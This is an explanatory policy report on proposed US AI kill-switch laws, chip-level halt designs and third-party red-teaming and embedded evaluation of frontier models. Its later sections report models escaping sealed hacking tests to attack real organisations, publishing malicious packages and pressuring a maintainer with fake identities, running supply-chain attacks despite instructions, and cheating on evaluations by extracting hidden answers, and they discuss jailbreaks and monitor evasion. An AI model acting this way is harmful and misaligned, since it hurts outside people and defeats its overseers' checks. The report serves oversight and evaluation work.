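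The FRONTIER Act covers development, deployment and internal use, and sets no minimum revenue for developers subject to an emergency order. Unless it provides otherwise, an order also applies to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. The order binds anyone who knows of it and acts together with the developer, which could include a cloud operator that kept the model running. It would not obviously bind someone who downloaded published weights and ran them independently.

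#### How long a halt could last

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce serves a provisional order under section 8 on 1 March. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If the developer waits until the last day, the decision is due by 10 April and the provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To extend the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding that the risk is imminent. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

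The courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to hear claims that the law is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the decision in court on ordinary legal grounds. A developer that requested a hearing on the first day could shorten the halt to 37 days. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but even one halt could seriously damage a company about to release a product.

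An order under Lieu's bill on the same date would give the developer until 3 March to ask for reconsideration, and the halt would continue in the meantime. Homeland Security would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington until 30 April. A judge could therefore review the order much sooner, but it would have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify when the department must lift it.

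The FRONTIER Act is more careful on this point. The Secretary must state in the order what would end it, and must lift any part of a restriction no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophe. This comes close to requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure that works. The Secretary must also notify Congress within three days and publish final orders, though with redactions. The other bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline.

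#### Whether developers would obey

A fine of $20 million a day would add up to $500 million, the minimum annual revenue in Lieu's bill, in 25 days. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to defy an order for much longer. Homeland Security could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order. The FRONTIER Act's threat of prison would probably have more effect on the executives of a very rich company than either fine.

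Lieu's bill deals better with a developer that claims to have obeyed. Once the developer confirms that it has carried out the order, officials must check, and the developer must preserve the weights and operational records. Section 8, by contrast, lets the government sue a developer that disobeys but doesn't require anyone to look for copies that are still running. Even an honest confirmation could be wrong, as OpenAI's slow search for its own models in July suggests.

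### The AI Emergency Button Act and the state of the bills

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, which the company would control. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, and Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay.

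As Kennedy has publicly described it, the bill does not call for a hardware switch or give the government a way to act when a company refuses. It would therefore do least in the situation that researchers designed chip licences for. ITPro reports that Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

None of the bills had become law by late November. The day before Kennedy's attempt, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that there was no timetable for a vote. On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Trahan had published an outline of changes to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to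 Broadband Breakfast, but no revised text had followed. The changes would let states keep stricter AI laws, many of which the original bill would override.

### A new target for attackers

Building a halt into chips would give attackers a new target, and the damage they could do depends on the design. If chips obeyed a signed stop command, a thief with the signing key could shut them all down at once. If chips ran on expiring licences instead, a thief could use a stolen key to keep them running but not to stop them. To stop them, a saboteur would have to block renewals until the licences ran out. That delay makes licences slow in an emergency, but it also gives some protection against sabotage.

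Dividing control of the key would make both theft and abuse harder. Cryptographers can split a signing key into shares so that, for example, any three of five parties can produce a valid signature together but no two can. Because the parties halt the chips by refusing to sign licences, requiring more of them to sign lets a smaller group force a halt. For example, any one party can halt the chips alone if all five must sign, whereas all five have to refuse if only one signature is needed.

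The table compares three arrangements using illustrative figures. It assumes that the five parties are independent and that, in a given year, each has a 5% chance of refusing to sign without good reason and a 5% chance of losing its key share to the same thief. If a halt is justified, each has a 20% chance of signing anyway.

| Signatures needed | Refusals needed for a halt | Chance of an unjustified halt | Chance that a justified halt fails | Chance that a thief can issue licences |
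|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Below 0.0001% | 67% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 23% | 0.03% | Below 0.0001% |

Requiring signatures from three of the five parties gives reasonable protection against every failure in the table, while the other arrangements are very weak against at least one. The advantage shrinks if the parties are not independent. Three close allies that always acted together could halt the chips whenever they liked. If all five parties stored their shares in the same kind of device, a thief might need to find only one flaw.

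Several parties may also take too long to agree. One compromise would let a single official order a short halt and require others to approve any extension. The FRONTIER Act makes the first order short, but the Secretary of Commerce can extend the halt without anyone's agreement. Both House bills require only consultation, and neither divides the initial decision among several people. The courts can overrule a secretary later.

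### Leverage over other countries

A country whose hospitals and companies rely on imported chips would depend on whoever renewed the chips' licences. A foreign government that controlled renewals could threaten to stop them during a trade dispute. The United States already has some of this power over models on American servers, as users in allied countries discovered in June 2026. Licensed chips would extend that power to models that people abroad run on their own machines.

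The fear has already affected the chip trade. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained back doors. Countries that distrust American chips can buy others or develop their own, which would reduce the share of the world's computing that the mechanism can halt.

Giving the importing country its own key would remove the threat, but it would also let that country renew licences for a training run that everyone else wanted to stop. Control could instead be shared. If three of five governments had to sign each licence, the exporter could not cut off the importer on its own, and the importer could not approve a forbidden run on its own. This could suit an international agreement, but it would be much less attractive to a government that wanted licences to keep chips from a rival, because that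 government would give up its power to refuse licences on its own.

Another protection, proposed by Petrie and colleagues, is to let a chip keep a set of permitted uses after its licence expires. A hospital could then keep running an approved model during a dispute between governments. Importers would still have to trust whoever drew up the list of permitted uses, and neither House bill gives foreign users much protection in the meantime. Lieu's bill requires the developer to notify users where practicable, but only the developer can ask Homeland Security to reconsider. Section 8 likewise gives only the developer a hearing.

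### Economic disruption

Paul also objected to the range of products that a broad rule could affect. A News quotes him asking whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Lieu's bill would exempt most such products, because few of them cost $100 million in computing to develop or earn $500 million a year. But a small prescription tool that relied on a frontier model would still stop working if the model were halted, even though the tool's maker had no duties under the bill.

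Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it "too aggressively or without clear standards". The AI Kill Switch Act does more to address overly aggressive use than unclear standards. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and a graduated response, in which a developer might slow the model, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version before shutting it down. But the department would have 90 days to write the rules on shutdown capability and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. Companies could therefore have to build the capability before they knew what the government considered good practice.

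A graduated response works well when one ability or one group of customers causes the danger. It is riskier with a system that is deceiving its operators, since each mild measure gives the system more time and may warn it that stronger ones are coming. Moving customers to an earlier version reduces this risk because operators can halt the suspect model at once, but the earlier version must be safe and free of the same fault.

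Supporters of Lieu's bill also dispute that the ability to halt models would hold the industry back. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared it to the brakes that allow a car to go fast, and argued that developers with reliable controls would win customers in higher-stakes markets. Customers may well value a switch that the developer uses carefully, but they have less reason to value one that officials could use without a clear standard.

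### The chip makers' opposition

A few days after the Chinese regulator's summons, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips did not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He argued that either one would be a permanent flaw, beyond the owner's control, that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He cited the failure of the Clipper chip as a precedent.

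Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers may refuse to buy a chip that Washington can stop, but the security argument could still be right. FlexHEG would address the concern about secrecy because its design would be public. Publishing the design does less about the risk of a flaw shared by millions of chips. Petrie's mixture of circuits would reduce that risk but not remove it.

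Reber criticized built-in switches but accepted the features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because those features are optional software that the user controls. A switch that only the chip's owner could use, like the one OpenAI's head of hardware requested a month later, would avoid much of his criticism. But stopping a developer that refuses to halt requires giving someone other than the owner control, and Nvidia would then be selling its customers a chip that another party could turn off.

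## What third-party red-teaming is and why it is asked for

A halt limits the harm after a model has become dangerous, while red-teaming is a way to find the danger earlier, preferably before release. Testers act as attackers and try to make a model, or the safeguards around it, fail. They might search for wording that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, or try to get a harmful action past the software that monitors an AI agent. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" played the enemy.

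### Red-teaming and other kinds of testing

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's account of a recent red-teaming exercise in which METR stress-tested the monitors OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving models. Testers in such an exercise succeed when they get something past the safeguard.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually on a fixed set of tasks. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-5, it had METR measure the model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human. This measurement doesn't require anyone to defeat a safeguard. Red-teamers test how much of a model's ability an attacker could use despite its safeguards.

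In an audit, an outsider checks whether a developer's claims are true or whether its practices meet a standard. METR came close to this when it reviewed a risk report Anthropic had written about its own models. Its reviewers read unredacted internal material, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. An auditor may examine the records of a red-team exercise without attacking anything.

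In a bug bounty, a company pays people who find flaws. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. A bounty can attract many attackers at little cost. If nobody claims the money, though, the company doesn't know whether skilled people tried hard and failed or never tried.

Government testers may use any of these methods, and some can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release, but under voluntary agreements, so a developer that declined to sign one could release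 a model the centre had not tested.

### From scope to publication

Before testing a model ahead of its release, the developer and the outside testers agree on the scope. For GPT-5, OpenAI sought outside tests of the model's autonomy on long tasks, its tendency to deceive and undermine oversight, its usefulness in planning laboratory work, and its skill at cyberattacks. The company describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. But if the developer chooses which risks to study, the testers may never look for dangers the developer has overlooked.

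The developer then gives the red-teamers access to the model. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members develop frontier models, recommends giving them a model with realistic safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and a clear statement of what the model should refuse. OpenAI reported in its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave testers of its o3 model early checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, as well as the final candidates for release. Early checkpoints give testers more time, but later training can introduce new flaws or remove old ones, so the final version needs testing too.

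TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time to test o3 and o4-mini than it had for an earlier model, o1, and expected that more effort would have revealed higher performance. Time matters especially for attacks that rarely work. If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. That would take three days for a program making 1,000 attempts a day, or a month for a person making 100 a day.

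Testers rephrase requests the model has refused, or spread a request over a long conversation so that each step seems harmless. A chemist might name a compound in a notation the model's filters do not recognise. Good testers record the exact prompts, the model version and how often each attack worked, because the developer must reproduce a problem before fixing it.

The testers' report goes to the developer, which may retrain the model, add a filter or restrict who can use it. A retest should include new variations of the attack, because a fix may block only the wording in the report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards against direct requests can fail against indirect ones. The retest should also cover ordinary requests, since a filter that stops the attack by refusing every chemistry question would make the model much less useful.

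Finally, the developer may summarise the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and the testers may publish their own account. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the public can rarely see the terms of these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A reader who learns that testers found no serious problem may not know how long they had or what the developer would not let them try.

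### Four premises

The argument for requiring outside testers has four premises: outsiders have no other way to check a developer's safety claims, the developer gains from a favourable result, outsiders bring skills and ideas that insiders lack, and their findings change the developer's decisions.

Outside checking is most clearly needed before release. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a developer's tests or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Once a model is public, anyone can attack it and publish the outcome. This allows some independent checking, but it comes too late to inform the release and does not cover models that the company uses only internally.

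A developer can't settle the matter entirely by publishing more, because some details would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting outsiders see confidential material and publish their conclusions. This is a good argument for letting someone outside the company see the evidence, but it doesn't establish that private testers must do the work, since a government institute could do it.

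Developers have an interest in a favourable result, since a serious finding could delay a product that competitors are racing to match. Hurel and colleagues point out that commercial pressure can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. A bad release also hurts the developer, which gives it some reason to test honestly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, for example, that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. But much of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the company, so its own losses may not make it careful enough. Hiring outside testers does not by itself solve the problem, because a tester who depends on the developer's goodwill has a similar conflict of interest.

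Developers accept that outsiders can have skills they lack. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders most commonly supplement a developer's own testing by contributing specialist knowledge. A biologist may see a risk that an AI researcher would miss, and an experienced hacker can judge whether a model's attack would work on a real network. The developer's own staff, however, know the system better and usually have more time to study it.

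Comparing what the two teams find is one way to measure how much outsiders add. Suppose insiders find 40 flaws and outsiders find 30, with 20 flaws on both lists. The outsiders have found half of the flaws that the insiders found. If every flaw was equally easy to find, the outsiders have probably found about half of all the flaws, which implies a total of 60, with ten still undiscovered. If the lists had only five flaws in common, the same method would give a total of 240, of which the two teams had found 65. A small overlap would be a strong reason to delay the release and keep looking. The estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

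It is harder to show that outside findings change decisions. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had advised against releasing an early version. Anthropic released a later version, but it was still training the model when Apollo tested it, so the advice may have made little difference. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluations may not achieve much if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A legal condition on release could give the findings that weight, whereas a voluntary test leaves the developer free to release the model anyway.

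### The developers' case for choosing when to use outsiders

In a report, the Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessment should complement internal testing rather than replace it, with developers bringing in outsiders when and where they are most likely to be useful. The report describes three purposes for outside assessment: confirming that a developer's tests were sound, challenging its conclusions with different methods, and supplying expertise and staff that it lacks. Red-teaming falls under the second, and the report calls it essential for understanding how safeguards fail.

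The report gives several reasons for being selective. Few organisations can do this work well and securely. Their methods vary in quality, and without common standards their results are hard to compare. Manual attacks take a lot of time, and even an expert team can miss a new method discovered after release. If a law suddenly required red-teaming for every frontier model, the few good teams might have to rush, and less capable ones would probably do the rest of the work.

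That shortage is a strong reason to concentrate on the most dangerous models, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide which models those are. The report suggests that limited outside confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, but the developer's own tests determine whether the model is far from it. A company that had badly underestimated its model's dangers would then ask for the least outside scrutiny. An outside body could avoid this by briefly assessing every frontier model itself and reserving longer engagements for those that looked dangerous.

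### What access decides

What testers can discover depends on how much access the developer gives them. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which a tester can only send requests and read the outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights, training data and development documents. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internal workings.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What remains unknown |
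|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether an ordinary user could get past the safeguards | What the model could do without them |
| Version without safeguards | What an attacker could do after defeating or removing the safeguards | Whether the safeguards on the released version work |
| Weights | How fine-tuning changes the model, and what happens inside it during a task | How the company uses and monitors the model |
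| Internal documents and logs | How the company tested the model, and whether it misbehaved in internal use | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Staff | Why the company made its decisions, and where the records are incomplete | Whether a statement is true, if no other evidence supports it |

More access to the model does not make up for a lack of access to the company. A tester with the weights could learn a lot about how a model behaves but nothing about whether anyone reads the alerts when it misbehaves. For example, a tester would have needed logs or interviews to learn that OpenAI's on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue before the Hugging Face attack.

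Early testers had much less access than later ones. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which examined GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risks. METR later described its early work for OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots. By early 2026, companies were giving it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies as a whole and is not tied to any release. METR still needed the companies' approval to publish their confidential information.

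Developers have a legitimate reason for caution, because each tester with access to a model is one more person a spy could bribe or hack. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The theft would have been far more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

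RUSI's paper, which Google supported, recommends controls that limit testers to the access they need, for only as long as they need it. The Frontier Model Forum goes further and would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That is sensible security advice, but testers often can't know in advance which information they will need. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer also decides what is necessary. Letting testers use sensitive material on the developer's premises would protect the weights better than sending out copies, and testers could still follow up on what they find.

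### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a standard way of stating how much confidence an audit deserves. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by third parties of developers' claims, systems and practices, with deep and secure access to confidential information. Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and depend heavily on what the company tells them. This is the best that current practice achieves, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
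- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and consider the risks of the whole company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At AAL-3, auditors take still less for granted about the company. This is not yet technically or organisationally possible.
- At AAL-4, checking is continuous and rigorous enough to rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the conclusions. This is not possible yet either.

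Even an excellent red-team attack on a finished model provides evidence mainly about that model. It can't show that the developer could find and stop every copy, which depends on the company's machines, staff and procedures. A regulator that wanted an outsider to confirm both safeguards before release would therefore need something closer to AAL-2 on the scale.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions remain valid. The conclusions would lapse automatically if the developer changed the model or its safeguards in a way that broke those conditions. Auditors could choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company selected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the verdict.

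The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could receive more work if companies or governments adopted its proposals. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The strongest case for auditing therefore comes partly from prospective auditors, much as developers make the strongest case for selective testing. Their interest does not make the argument wrong, and the paper openly discusses the limits of current audits.

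### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". This arrangement is meant to address a weakness of testing models just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can study models during training and internal use, and see how staff respond to warnings.

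Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and announced on 15 October that METR had also begun work. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators and that METR is the only one in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosafety organisation in the bottom tier, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

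On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour are. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

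Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe their terms in some detail, which allows a comparison with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
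| Access | Tools and systems broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Information on four agreed questions, for specific models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | No prior approval, and redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes | Its own conclusions, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

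METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer than Transluce's at OpenAI to what the two chief executives promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation, because such a model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. But Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

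Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so publicly.

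OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. On the published terms he is right that it is a retreat, though the programme is new and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

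A dispute over three dismissals has made the restrictions on staff look worse. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could lose one of their best sources, even where the rules let them question staff.

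### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the tester

An evaluator can work for a separate organisation and still depend on the developer. Under current voluntary arrangements, the developer chooses its evaluators and can decline to work with them again. Anthropic lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

Money is the most obvious source of dependence. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have also run a joint business group since a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fee, but a damaging report could hurt their joint business. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with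 the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal could be a sign of independence, but an evaluator that has discussed a sale with a developer may hope for another offer. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

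Nonprofit evaluators can avoid taking fees. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But in October, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. The testimony suggests that paying evaluators from another source would not be enough to remove this pressure, because they would still depend on developers for access to the leading models and would have little to evaluate without it.

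A developer that can choose among evaluators might also look for a lenient one. Suppose five competent teams each have an independent 20% chance of missing a certain serious flaw. A developer that privately hired all five and published only the most favourable report would have a 67% chance of being able to show a clean result, compared with 20% if it had chosen one team in advance. Requiring developers to register each engagement before it began would expose this practice, because the public would know how many reports to expect.

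Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms to prevent such shopping, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also call for new ways to pay auditors. Newsom's experts went further and asked California to consider having state officials assign evaluators. An evaluator assigned by the state could criticise a developer without fearing that the developer would choose someone else next time. The officials would need enough expertise to choose well and some protection against pressure from the companies.

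### Tests that reached real organisations

Red-teaming can cause the kind of harm it is intended to prevent. To measure a model's full hacking ability, testers may switch off its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to break into a computer. This harms nobody outside the test if the target is part of a sealed simulation, but if the environment is set up wrongly, the model may attack a real organisation while its operators think it is still in the exercise.

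Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and then broke into other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that they had broken into three organisations in tests going back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library for programmers, and it ran on 15 systems. METR is now investigating the incidents, according to Tom's Guide. Its work includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether the models' training encouraged the behaviour.

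Even a rare failure becomes likely over many tests. If each run had an independent one in 10,000 chance of reaching an outside system, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 runs would reach one. OpenAI launched more runs than that in July. A wrong network setting is worse than this calculation suggests because it exposes every run at once, but it is also easier to prevent. Testers can check the setting before they start by having a harmless program try to reach the internet.

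Outside testing can add to the danger by putting powerful models without safeguards in more places, including some small organisations with modest security teams. The seven risks that Hurel and colleagues list mainly concern what people might do with their access, such as stealing a model or keeping a password. A security plan for red-teaming also has to cover what the model might do with the tools its testers give it. At a minimum, the plan has to give the model no route to the internet and no real passwords, and have someone watching who can stop the run immediately.

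Testing on the developer's premises would mean fewer copies of the model, but it would not guarantee safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both responsible for tests that reached outside systems. The developer and the outside tester should also agree before the first run on who can stop a run and who will warn any organisation the model reaches. Otherwise, each might wait for the other to act while the model continues.

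## What red-teaming results show and what they cannot

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in its tests had been attacking real people. It was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an older one. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times across the two ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against people or organisations outside the exercise.

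Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. The other five models never did, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. A model that went out of bounds as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would still get through nine runs without doing so 77% of the time, so these results do not show that the five models were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

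The percentages also do not predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. OpenAI also notes that the prompt named systems that were in and out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the internet.

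### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then built a test for this behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used 100 scenarios in which an agent had repeatedly failed at a hard hacking exercise and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another AI model simulated the internet and everyone on it, so the agent could not reach anyone real. The researchers ran each scenario five times and recorded whether the agent attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on outside software that its target relied on.

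The older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent had finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. For some extremely hard hacking tasks, the company placed a decoy answer that an agent could reach only by attacking part of the test equipment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and that Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI measured whether the model would attack two particular services, while AISI measured whether it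 would attack strangers' software. But anyone who saw only OpenAI's result could have concluded that Astra had stopped exceeding its instructions.

AISI tested Astra before its release, with the cyber classifiers off. OpenAI included AISI's finding in the system card but left it out of the launch announcement, as Socket points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. It could defend the release because customers would get the model with its classifiers on, and Souly and colleagues thought these would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. AISI's test did not measure how much the classifiers would have blocked.

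### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, in this case the length of task it can complete half the time. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

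| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

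METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other scores OpenAI supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's evidence rather than METR's measurement. AISI has this problem too, and reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

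### Tests of the safeguards themselves

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help it is supposed to refuse. By December 2025, AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for requests in general, had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The government called this a 40-fold improvement.

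Two months later, AISI announced an automated method that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours in the earlier result measured how long skilled people took with the methods they knew at the time, so a new method can undo that kind of progress even if the model stays the same.

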